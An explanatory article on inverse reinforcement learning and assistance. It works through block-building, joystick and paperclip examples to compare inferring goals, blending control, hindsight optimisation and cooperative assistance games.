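# Inferring a person's goal in order to help: inverse reinforcement learning and why it is hard in high-dimensional settings

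## What an assistant has to work out

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a person's goal from their behavior. IRL represents the goal as a reward function, which gives higher numbers to states or actions that serve the goal better. One use for IRL is in artificial assistants, such as chatbots or household robots, which rarely start with a full statement of what the user wants. An assistant can watch what the user does, infer the goal, and then act to achieve it.

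*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a three-page abstract as its earliest reference for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998). Ng and Russell followed in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and most of the later literature builds on their statement of the problem. Economists had separately developed nearly the same mathematics. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares IRL with a branch of econometrics that recovers people's preferences from their choices over time. Economists mostly use these preferences to predict how people would respond to a new tax or policy, while engineers use them to train machines.

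In a simple example of this inference, a person is building something out of blocks with an artificial helper alongside. The helper can see the blocks and everything the person does, but it has never seen the person's plan, and the two do not talk. In the smallest version worth studying, one block is already on the ground, and the plan is either a wall of four blocks in a row or a tower of four blocks in a stack.

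### The builder's problem

Suppose for now that the person builds alone. The state, s, is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means which cells hold blocks and where the person is standing. An action, a, is a single move, such as placing a block, breaking one, stepping aside or doing nothing. The transition rule, p(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. With blocks the next state is certain, since a block stays where the person puts it, but a robot arm that sometimes drops things would need probabilities between 0 and 1. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions that gives the probability of each action in every state.

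The reward comes from the plan. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, who turned the block-building case into a full-sized computer game, score each step by edit distance: the smallest number of placings and breakings that would turn the current blocks into the finished structure. A step that shortens the distance by one earns +1, and a step that lengthens it by one earns −1. (The formula they print subtracts the other way round, which would punish correct blocks. The signs here follow their text.)

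The plan is the reward parameter, θ. If θ changes from "wall" to "tower", the reward for the same block on top of the first one goes from −1 to +1. In this game θ is a picture of the finished structure, but it can be anything that encodes a goal. For a programming assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a set of tests that the code should pass. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person wants paperclips and staples, and θ is a single number between 0 and 1, the weight on paperclips.

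A builder cares about more than the next step, so the quantity to maximise is the discounted return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the plan is the wall, three blocks are missing, so with γ = 0.9 and no mistakes, the return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

The action value, Q(s, a), is the return that the person can expect from taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards:

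Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. For the wall-builder, placing the next block in the row has a Q of 2.71. Pausing for one step has a Q of 0.9 × 2.71, or 2.44. Putting a block on top of the first one gives a reward of −1 now and leaves four useful steps, one to break the stray block and three to finish the wall, for a Q of about 2.10. In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q. The gaps between these values depend on the discount. With γ = 1, all three actions would tie at 3, because the rewards would add up to the distance closed regardless of delay.

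A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of states, actions, a transition rule, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the blocks came to be where they are.

### Running the problem backwards

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy. An algorithm tries actions, collects rewards and shifts towards the actions that bring a higher return. This works well when somebody can write down the reward. Rawat and Rust's example is chess, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. There is no equally obvious way to score cleaning a table or scrambling an egg.

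IRL takes behaviour as input, usually a set of trajectories, each recording the states a person passed through and the actions they took there. From this it infers a reward function, or the parameter θ of one, that would account for the behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the input as either an agent's whole policy or its observed behaviour. A helper realistically has only the second, because it sees what the person did in the states that came up, but not what they would have done in others.

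IRL needs some assumption that links behaviour to goals. Ng and Russell assumed that the behaviour is optimal, meaning that each action the person takes has the highest available Q. Without such an assumption, the record of a building session can't reveal the person's goal, because a tower-builder who always puts blocks in the wrong place would look just like a wall-builder.

Imitation learning is a simpler approach that copies demonstrations. It fits a policy directly to pairs of states and actions, without inferring the purpose of the actions. That may be enough for a robot that has to repeat a task by itself. It suits a helper less well, because a cell that the person has just filled no longer needs a block. To be useful, the helper has to know which cells still need blocks, and that depends on the person's plan.

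In the classical view of assistance, therefore, the helper first infers the person's goal and then selects actions that help the person reach it. The second step requires keeping track of whose goal it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches someone's morning routine and learns that they want coffee. The robot should help that person get coffee rather than adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself. In the block case, this means that helper and person share one score, computed from the person's θ, so a correct block earns the same +1 whoever places it.

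### What the helper has to go on

Only the person knows the plan, so only the person's policy can depend on θ. The helper's policy can depend only on the history, meaning the states so far and the actions both of them have taken. The helper can summarise what that history reveals in a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible goal. Before the person has acted, the belief might be 0.5 for the wall and 0.5 for the tower.

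To update the belief the helper needs a human model, an assumed rule that says how likely each action is, given the goal. Suppose that the person's next move will be to place a block either beside the first one or on top of it, and that people get this right 80% of the time. A wall-builder then goes beside with probability 0.8, and a tower-builder does so, by a slip, with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each goal by the probability of the observed action under that goal, and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

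new b(θ) = b(θ) × π_H(a | s, θ) ÷ (the same product summed over all goals)

Here b is the belief and π_H is the human model. If the person places a block beside the first, the wall's probability rises to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. A second block further along the row would raise it to about 0.94, if the same error rate applies. A second block on top of the first would return it to 0.5. These numbers all depend on the 80% figure. If people place blocks at random, the observations carry no information and a belief of 0.94 is wrong.

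The helper still has to choose its own move. Suppose it has one block to place and only the reward from that block counts. At a belief of 0.5, any placement has an expected reward of zero, since it is as likely to earn −1 as +1. If the helper instead waits one step and watches, the person's move will shift its belief to 0.8 for one plan or the other. The helper can then place its block with an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, or 0.54 after discounting. Waiting is the better action, even though it builds nothing, because the helper learns which plan is more likely.

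A decision problem of this kind is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a sequential decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. The hidden part is normally physical, such as the position of an object behind a wall. Here the blocks are in plain view and the hidden part is θ, which stays fixed during the building. A policy for a POMDP maps beliefs to actions, rather than states to actions as in an MDP. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in the setting they study, the person and the robot have a best pair of policies that depend only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so both can ignore the rest of the history without doing worse.

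A helper also needs to know more about the goal for some tasks than for others. Laidlaw and colleagues note that digging a foundation takes very little knowledge of the plan, while adding the final decorations takes specific knowledge. A helper can therefore be useful long before it is confident about the exact goal.

### Three meanings of "high-dimensional"

With two goals and a handful of cells, all of this can be worked out by hand. The first doubts concern larger problems. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes an alternative to the classical view, partly because inferring intentions "can be difficult in high-dimensional settings". Arora and Doshi list among the central challenges of IRL that the work needed to solve a problem grows disproportionately with its size. A setting can be large in at least three respects, which neither source distinguishes here,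 and the game that Laidlaw and colleagues built is large in all of them. It runs in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break cubic blocks, and the plans are houses that participants in an earlier study had designed.

The game's grid measures 11 × 10 × 10, or 1,100 cells, and each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. For every cell, the helper receives the block type, which player (if any) is standing there and which player last changed it. That is 3,300 entries at every step, before counting the players' inventories and the clock. The number of possible states grows far faster than the number of entries. Rawat and Rust give the general rule that a grid with N points along each of d dimensions has N^d states. A robot arm with six joints and 100 positions per joint therefore has a trillion states. Ten block types in 1,100 cells allow 10^1,100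 arrangements.

There can also be many possible goals. A house in the game can fill a space of up to 9 × 8 × 8, or 576 cells, and Laidlaw and colleagues put the number of possible goals at around 10^400. By their count, earlier studies of the same kind of problem had fewer than 20. The update in the wall-or-tower case stores a probability for every goal and recalculates each one after every action. No computer can do that for 10^400 goals, so any method that works at this scale has to represent the belief more compactly.

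Finally, the sequence of actions can be long. A building session in the game lasts up to 1,500 steps. The game defines over 20,000 actions for the helper, although the rules usually forbid all but a few at any moment. Even with only two sensible moves at each step, 1,500 steps would allow about 10^451 different sequences. Length matters to both halves of the classical view, because an action's value depends on everything that may follow it, and the evidence about the goal arrives in small pieces over the whole session.

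These sizes can vary independently. A camera filming the wall-or-tower builder would record a million pixels per frame, but there would still be only two possible goals. Someone keying in an eight-digit number shows an observer just one digit at a time, but there are a hundred million numbers they could intend to enter. A method that works on the camera images may be no use for the keypad, so evidence from one case doesn't settle whether it works in the other.

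### Where the views part

In the classical view, an assistant should infer the reward parameter θ from what the person does and then act on the result. A second view treats the person and the assistant as partners in an assistance game. They share one reward function, but only the person observes its parameter, so the person has a reason to signal the goal. In a third view, the assistant acts to increase the person's empowerment, which is how much the person's actions influence what happens later, without inferring θ.

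The disagreement between them comes down to four questions:

- Does behaviour determine a goal, or do many different goals fit the same behaviour?
- Can an assistant infer a goal when each observation consists of thousands of numbers or more?
- Can it do so when there are far too many possible goals to list?
- Does an assistant need to know the goal in order to help?

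## Inferring the goal first and then acting on it

### Why infer a reward at all

One reason for an assistant to infer a person's goal, even though copying their behavior would take less work, is that a reward function is usually much smaller than a policy. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a grid of 128 × 128 cells where a simulated expert collected rewards. They divided the grid into 64 square regions and gave about one in ten a positive reward. Sixty-four numbers, most of them zero, therefore described the expert's goal completely, while a policy has to specify a direction for each of the 16,384 cells.

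Abbeel and Ng compared their IRL algorithm with three simple methods of copying the expert. One repeated whatever the expert had done in a cell and moved at random in cells where it had never seen the expert. The other two recorded how often the expert went in each direction within a region, and then either followed those frequencies or always took the most common direction. The IRL algorithm came close to the expert's score after only a few demonstrations. Cell-by-cell copying needed far more demonstrations, and the regional methods never came close, because one rule per region is too coarse to express a good route. The comparison slightly favors IRL, because Abbeel and Ng built the rewards from the same 64 regions that they gave the algorithm.

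A reward function also still applies after changes in the environment that would make a policy useless, a point Arora and Doshi credit to Russell. Even a slight change, such as in how often an action fails, may stop a policy learned under the old conditions from working, and there is no straightforward way to revise the policy. The reward function at most needs extending to new states. Abbeel and Ng give the example of highway driving, where a car can't replay an expert's recorded route because the other cars will be in different places.

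An assistant also has reason to infer the goal because the person may be unable to do what they want, and one that copies them copies their limits too. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) points out that someone steering a robot arm often has a noisy joystick with fewer directions of movement than the arm, which puts many goals out of reach. In the paper's experiment, once the robot was fairly sure which object the person wanted, it rotated its hand for the grasp. The joysticks controlled only where the hand was, so copying their movements could not have produced that rotation.

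People often can't write the reward down themselves. Abbeel and Ng say that they can drive well but would not trust themselves to set weights for following distance, lane choice, speed and other factors. They describe the idea that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" as a presupposition of reinforcement learning.

### From optimal behaviour to feature counts

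According to Arora and Doshi, Russell suggested IRL partly as a way to model human and animal behaviour. Ng and Russell turned it into an optimisation problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They began by characterising every reward function under which the observed policy is optimal. A great many functions meet this condition, including the one that gives zero reward everywhere, so they needed a rule for choosing among them.

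Ng and Russell's rule chooses the reward function that most separates the observed policy from the alternatives. The separation is the Q value of the person's action minus that of the next-best action, added up over all states. For the wall-builder's first move, with Q values of 2.71 for placing the block and 2.44 for pausing, the gap is 0.27. The rule caps the size of the rewards, because otherwise multiplying every reward by ten would count as an improvement. Linear programming, a standard and fast optimisation method, can solve this problem. Ng and Russell gave one version for a table of rewards over a finite set of states, another for rewards built from weighted features, and a third for the realistic case in which only some recorded trajectories are available.

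Four years later Abbeel and Ng asked for something easier. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of a state and w gives their weights. For a car, the features might be which lane it is in and how far away the nearest car is. The return that a policy earns then depends on the policy only through its feature expectations, the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect to run up:

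μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …], so that expected return = w · μ(π)

If a learner's feature expectations equal the expert's, the learner earns the same return as the expert, whatever the weights are. If they differ by at most ε, the returns also differ by at most ε, provided the weights are not too large. The learner can therefore do as well as the expert on the expert's reward function without identifying it.

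The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and computes its feature expectations. It then finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is below ε, it stops. Otherwise it uses ordinary reinforcement learning to compute the best policy for those weights, adds this policy to the list and looks for new weights. When it finishes, some mixture of the policies on the list has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. To follow the mixture, the learner picks one policy at random at the start of each run, using the mixture's probabilities, and sticks to it for that run.

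Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds grows with k, the number of features, and not with the number of states. They also bound the number of demonstrations m that are enough to come within ε of the expert's return with probability 1 − δ:

m ≥ 2k ÷ (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

For the grid, with its 64 features and γ of 0.99, this formula requires about 100,000 demonstrations to stay within 10% of the largest possible return with 95% confidence, though a handful was enough in practice. The bound covers the worst case and is little help in estimating how many times a person would have to show an assistant what they want.

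Abbeel and Ng also tested the method in a driving simulator, on a three-lane highway where the car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all the others. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including "nice", which avoids collisions and prefers the right lane, and "nasty", which hits as many cars as possible. The learned drivers reproduced all five. In the nice style, both the demonstrator and the learned driver spent about 60% of the time in the right lane. In the nasty style, the demonstrator was in collision about 12% of the time and the learned driver about 13%. The learned weights also made sense, with collisions weighted −0.08 for the nice driver and +0.23 for the nasty one. However, Abbeel and Ng chose by eye among the policies produced by 30 rounds of the algorithm, and they had no true reward to compare against, so they could judge only whether the driving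 looked alike.

They acknowledge that the learned weights may differ from the expert's. That is acceptable for a machine that will take over the same task in the same environment. The result is weaker for an assistant, because the guarantee covers only the conditions in which the demonstrations took place, and part of the appeal of learning a reward function was that it would also apply in other conditions.

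### Probabilities instead of a single answer

An assistant that has seen two minutes of behaviour should be uncertain about the person's goal, and a single set of weights cannot represent that uncertainty. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) instead keep a probability distribution over reward functions. They start from a prior, the belief held before any observation, and update it as in the wall-or-tower calculation, but over a continuum of hypotheses rather than two.

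The possible reward functions form a continuum, so a computer can't list them all. Ramachandran and Amir's PolicyWalk instead draws samples with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the reward functions that visits each region in proportion to its probability. If there is little evidence, the samples stay scattered, and the assistant can tell that it doesn't know the person's goal. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a sampler that does less computation at each step than PolicyWalk, copes better with larger problems and also handles continuous spaces.

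The update needs a human model, and the usual one replaces a fixed error rate, such as the 80% accuracy of the block-builders, with one that depends on the stakes. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each action with probability

P(a | s, θ) = exp(βQ(s, a; θ)) ÷ Σ exp(βQ(s, a′; θ))

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The number β sets how much rarer: at β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always taking the best action.

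Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to whole trajectories. Many different mixtures of behaviour have the feature counts that Abbeel and Ng's method tries to match. Ziebart and colleagues pick the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most spread-out distribution that still has the right average counts, so that the model adds no preference that the data do not call for. When actions have certain outcomes, this gives

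P(ξ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ξ)) ÷ Z(θ)

Here ξ is a trajectory, f(ξ) is its feature counts, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f) over every possible trajectory, which makes the probabilities add up to one and becomes very costly to compute in large problems. The weights θ that best fit the data are those that make the observed trajectories as probable as possible. To find them, take the logarithm, which is θ · f(ξ) − log Z(θ), and work out how it changes with θ:

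gradient = f(observed) − Σ P(ξ | θ) f(ξ)

This is the observed feature counts minus the counts that the current weights predict. If the person uses highways more than the model predicts, the weight on highways goes up. The adjustments stop when the observed and predicted counts match.

Suppose a driver can take a highway (f = 1) or a back road (f = 0) and takes the highway on eight days out of ten. At θ = 0 the model predicts an even split, so the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and θ should rise. At θ = 1.39 the model predicts exp(1.39) ÷ (exp(1.39) + 1) = 0.8, and the gradient is zero. If the driver always took the best route, as Ng and Russell assumed, only an exact tie between the two roads could explain those ten days. Ziebart's group fitted the model to similarly inconsistent data, more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from Pittsburgh taxi drivers, and used it to recommend routes.

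In cognitive science, *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposes nearly the same calculation as an account of how people infer each other's goals. In this account, an observer assumes that the other person is planning sensibly towards some goal, works out a sensible plan for each possible goal, and uses Bayes' rule to compare those plans with what the person does. If the account is right, an assistant built this way should make roughly the same guesses as a human onlooker. It may also make the same mistakes, because an observer can expect good planning from someone who is tired, distracted or bad at the task.

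### A belief worked through to a decision

A small example combines these pieces. A person is steering a robot arm towards either a cup on the left or a canteen on the right, and the assistant starts with a belief of 0.5 for each. At every step the person pushes the joystick left or right. Pushing left has a value of 2 if the person wants the cup and 1 if they want the canteen, while pushing right has a value of 1 if they want the cup and 2 if they want the canteen. In this example, β = 1.

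Someone who wants the cup pushes left with probability e² ÷ (e² + e¹) = 0.73, and someone who wants the canteen does so with probability 0.27. The ratio of these probabilities is e, or about 2.72, so each push to the left multiplies the odds that the person wants the cup by e, and each push to the right divides them by e.

At each step the assistant can also nudge the arm towards the cup. A nudge gains 1 if the person wants the cup and loses 3 if they don't, because they then have to undo it. Doing nothing gains 0, and the person's next push is equally informative whether or not the assistant nudges. If the assistant assigns probability p to the person wanting the cup, the expected gain from a nudge is p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, which is positive when p is above 0.75.

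| Pushes to the left | Odds on the cup | Belief in the cup | Expected gain from a nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.73 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

After the first push, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.73 to the cup being the goal. This is just below the threshold for helping, so it waits and helps after the second push. The threshold depends on the penalty for a wrong nudge. If that penalty were only 1, the threshold would be 0.5 and the assistant would help after the first push.

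All the numbers depend on β. If this person is clumsier than the assistant supposes, with a true β of 0.5, each push multiplies the odds by only 1.65, and two pushes justify a belief of 0.73 rather than the assistant's 0.88. The assistant nudges because it expects to gain 0.52 on average, but it actually loses an average of 0.08.

### Learning each person's habits

A Boltzmann-rational person makes random slips. Real people also depart from the best course in regular ways, and adjusting β can't capture that. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who leaves home for either a grocery store to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. Two routes to the store take equally long, but the person always takes the one that goes north first, through a park. If they set off due east, an observer who assumes only that people take shortest paths can't tell which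 goal they have, since east is a good start towards both. But an observer who knows the habit concludes that they are going to work.

GRAIL (Goal Recognition Alignment through Imitation Learning) learns its model of the human from examples instead of assuming one. It trains a separate policy for each candidate goal on recordings of someone pursuing that goal. Given the start of a new trajectory, it measures how far each policy's actions are from the person's and picks the goal whose policy is closest. Elhadad and colleagues tried three ways of training the policies. Behavioural cloning is plain imitation learning. GAIL trains a policy until another network can't distinguish its trajectories from the recorded ones. AIRL is a form of IRL that learns a reward function along with the policy, though GRAIL uses only the policy to recognise goals.

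They recreated the park example on a 9 × 9 grid with two goals. Having seen the first 20–40% of a path, every version of GRAIL identified the goal perfectly. The comparison method, GRAQL, which learns the value of each action by reinforcement learning and expects people to follow those values, had an F1 score of around 0.3 to 0.5. (F1 combines how many of a method's identifications are right with how many of the true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.)

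A wrong assumption about people does the most damage when there are many goals to separate. GRAQL assumes that demonstrators take shortest paths. When they made pointless turns instead, behavioural cloning scored 0.84 and GRAQL 0.57, given six goals and 30% of the path. With two goals and only 10% of the path, GRAQL was slightly ahead, at 0.83 against 0.80. When the demonstrators did take shortest paths, GRAQL beat behavioural cloning throughout, although GAIL overtook GRAQL at six goals.

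GRAIL also took little time and data to train. Behavioural cloning took about five seconds per goal on the grid, against roughly 300 for GRAQL, and needed just seven demonstrations of each goal. But those demonstrations have to come from people with the same quirks and cover every goal the assistant might meet. Elhadad and colleagues generated theirs artificially, fixed the list of goals beforehand, and did not test what happens when the environment changes. The learned policies fit this person better, but they lose some of the appeal of a reward function because nothing in the design lets them carry over to a new layout.

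The GRAIL paper also did not test whether the system could help anyone. GRAIL returns the best-scoring goal, but its scores are not calibrated probabilities. An assistant that must check whether a goal's probability is above 0.75 would first have to calibrate them.

### Blending the person's command with the robot's

Much of the research on the helping half of the classical view comes from shared autonomy, in which a person and a robot control the same machine together. The usual approach predicts the person's goal and then steers partly towards it. In the form that Dragan and Srinivasa set out in *A policy blending formalism for shared control* (2013), the robot works out what it would do by itself if the likeliest goal were the right one, and mixes this with the person's command:

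motion = (1 − α) × person's command + α × robot's action

The blend α reflects the robot's confidence. In the version that Javdani and colleagues used for comparison, confidence is 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the nearest object and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D were 40 centimetres, the robot would supply a quarter of the motion at 30 centimetres from the object and three quarters at 10. Beyond 40 centimetres, the person would supply all of it.

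Blending is simple and keeps the person in charge while the robot is unsure. However, on a cluttered table the robot may be unsure until the hand has almost arrived, which is too late to help much. It may also hold back unnecessarily. Suppose the cup is 4 units ahead and 3 to the left, and the canteen is 4 ahead and 3 to the right. Both are 5 units away, and a small step forward brings the hand closer to each by about 0.8 units per unit moved. The robot can safely move forward without knowing which object the person wants. If the objects were directly to the left and right, every step towards one would be a step away from the other, and the robot would do better to wait for the person.

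### Acting on the whole belief

Javdani and colleagues wanted a robot that would take that step forward. They treat the problem as a POMDP whose hidden part is the goal, and choose each action by its expected cost over all the goals, weighted by the belief. (They count costs where other authors count rewards, so lower is better.)

The robot infers the person's goal using maximum-entropy IRL, which treats a goal as likelier the more efficiently the person's commands serve it. The predictor uses only those commands, each judged from the arm's position when the person gave it. If it used only the arm's path, the robot's own movements would count as evidence. A robot that already favoured the cup would move the arm towards it, and its confidence that the person wanted the cup would rise without any new evidence from the person.

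A single object also allows many grasps, and one illustration shows 16 for a ball. To choose how to help, the method sets the cost of reaching an object to the lowest cost among its grasps. To interpret the person's commands, it uses a soft minimum over the costs of all the grasps, because the person might be aiming for any of them.

Exact solutions of POMDPs are out of reach for a problem like this, so Javdani and colleagues use an approximation called QMDP, or hindsight optimisation:

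Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g) × Q_g(x, a, u)

For each goal g, Q_g is the cost of taking action a from position x while the person commands u, and then finishing the task as well as possible with g known. The robot averages these costs using its belief b and takes the action with the lowest average. Each problem is easy to solve when the goal is known, and the average is a short sum, so the robot can respond at once. To simplify further, the experiments compute Q_g as if the person will stop steering and the robot will finish alone.

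The formula's shortcut is to treat g as known, which amounts to acting as if all doubt about the goal will vanish after the next step. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) explains that this is the best case for the robot's uncertainty, so the estimated cost is never higher than the true one. A robot that makes this assumption will never try to find out what the person wants, because it expects to learn that without trying.

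A change to the cup-and-canteen example shows how this can lead to a worse choice. In the new version, the assistant can help only once, with either object, and each step of delay multiplies the gain by 0.9. It can also ask a question that reveals the goal but reduces the gain by 0.1. At a belief of 0.5, asking is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Waiting and watching is worth only about 0.46, because each push is a weak hint and the assistant does best to wait until pushes one way outnumber pushes the other way by three, so asking is better. But QMDP assigns waiting a value of 0.9, on the assumption that the goal will be plain one step later, so an assistant using it always chooses waiting over asking.

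Javdani and colleagues accept this limitation for shared autonomy, where the person steers constantly and so the robot keeps receiving information without seeking it. They cite work on other tasks of this kind in which QMDP did about as well as methods that plan to gather information, and they expect people would find constant questions annoying. Their case is weaker when the person acts rarely or a single wrong move has serious consequences.

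### Faster help that people did not prefer

Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimisation with blending in a study of ten people, nine men and one woman, who all had experience in robotics but had not seen the system before. A canteen, a block and a cup stood on a table in front of a robot arm. Participants steered the hand with two joysticks, one for the horizontal plane and one for height, and pressed a button to close it. After some practice, each participant picked up every object once with each system. Half began with blending and half with hindsight optimisation. The researchers did not explain how either system worked.

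People finished significantly faster (p = 0.006) and gave significantly less joystick input (p = 0.021) with hindsight optimisation than with blending. Some of this gain may come from how the tested version of blending measured confidence. It used distance, so it gave no help at the start of a trial, when the hand was far from everything, while hindsight optimisation helped from the start.

If anything, the ratings favoured blending, although the researchers had also predicted that people would prefer hindsight optimisation, the faster system. Asked how much they would like to use each system, participants gave blending an average of 4.9 on a seven-point scale and hindsight optimisation 4.1. When they chose between the two on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation), the average was 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant, which is not surprising with ten people.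 Participants recognised that they had been quicker with hindsight optimisation, but they felt more in control with blending. One participant who had learned to go faster with hindsight optimisation still complained that it seemed to have a mind of its own.

The recordings suggest a reason. Some of the people who liked hindsight optimisation had changed how they steered, letting the robot do most of the moving and using the joystick only to correct its choice of object. One of them never pushed forward or back in any of three trials with that system, because the robot was already moving towards all the objects along that axis. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot, sometimes in places where it would have made the same movement even if it had been certain of their goal. For them the problem was the cost function, which was crudely based on distance to the object, so the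 robot could identify the right object and still reach for it in a way they did not want.

Javdani and colleagues' system assumes that a person steers as if no help were coming. The people who adapted also violated this assumption, because someone who expects help gives different commands for the same goal. The researchers propose modelling the person and the robot as two players in a game to account for this.

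## Treating the person as a partner who signals the goal

People steer differently when they expect help, as some of Javdani and colleagues' participants did. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024) reports a related effect with assistive robot arms. When the robot shows people what it has inferred, they change how they use the joystick, and a robot that accounts for this change infers their goals more accurately. Standard IRL can't represent such changes because it models the person as acting alone and the assistant as only observing.

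Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that IRL rules out a lot of useful teaching because it assumes that the person does the task efficiently. Making a cup of coffee as fast as possible is a poor way to teach a robot to make coffee. A better teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is and say what to do if the pot is left on the hot plate too long. Instead of only watching, the robot could ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making a cup under guidance, even if the coffee might turn out undrinkable.

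### From a hidden goal to a shared game

An older model already let the assistant act while it was still learning. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) describes an assistant that watches someone pursue a goal and picks actions to lower the overall cost of reaching it. The model is a POMDP in which the goal is the hidden state. In a 2014 article with the same title, Fern and colleagues called it a hidden-goal Markov decision process, made up of the environment, a set of possible goals and the person's policy, which is how they act under each goal.

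In that model the person is part of the environment. Their policy is a fixed fact about the world, like the chance that a robot arm drops a block, so the model can't express a reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) makes the person a second player who also chooses a policy. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game. It extends the Markov decision process to two players, who both see the state, with:

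- two sets of actions, A_H for the person and A_R for the assistant;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), which depends on both actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and one reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) for both players;
- a starting distribution P₀(s₀, θ) over the first state and the reward parameter.

The game starts with a random draw of s₀ and θ from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the person sees which θ came up. At each step both choose an action, see what the other did and earn the same reward. A pair of policies is worth the discounted reward that it earns on average over those draws:

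J(π_H, π_R) = E[Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ)]

The person teaches and the assistant learns only as far as this raises their shared score, J, which includes no separate reward for teaching or learning.

The definition assumes that the person knows θ from the start. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study people who are still learning what they want by trying things, and warn that inference can fail when it assumes their choices are nearly optimal.

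### Giving up a little to be understood

The paperclips-and-staples example shows how teaching can help. The person moves once and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The assistant then moves once, alone, and can make 90 of either item or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, with every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an assistant that will learn nothing more about θ should act as if θ were equal to its average under the assistant's current belief.

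Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so someone working alone would make two staples. An assistant that expects people to act this way concludes that θ is below 0.5. It acts on the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this person. If the person had made one of each, the assistant would have concluded that θ was 0.5 and made 50 of both, worth 50. The person would lose 0.02 on their own items but gain 4.1 on the assistant's.

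The same arithmetic shows when the sacrifice is worthwhile. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), and one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51. The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the assistant would do so only at exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate the assumption that demonstrations are efficient.

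They also ran simulations on a grid where several places could hold rewards. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. An instructive one visited both good areas. Over 500 random reward functions, robots that watched the instructive demonstrations lost significantly less reward through mistakes about the goal. Because the demonstrators were algorithms, the simulations don't show whether people teach this way.

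A follow-up varied how efficient the robot expected its teacher to be, and the robot did best when it expected moderately noisy behaviour. If it expected perfection, many reward functions predicted the same path, so the teacher could not show the robot which was right.

### Planning around one human policy

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that finding the best pair of policies can be reduced to solving a POMDP, even though two players with different information have to coordinate their choices. They imagine a coordinator who does not know θ. At each step the coordinator gives the person a rule, such as "place a block at the side if you want a wall and on top if you want a tower", and tells the assistant what to do. The coordinator then learns about θ from the person's action. This leaves a single decision-maker facing a POMDP with one hidden state for every combination of s and θ, though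 the list of possible rules is very long. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor and found that solutions to larger problems also involve teaching.

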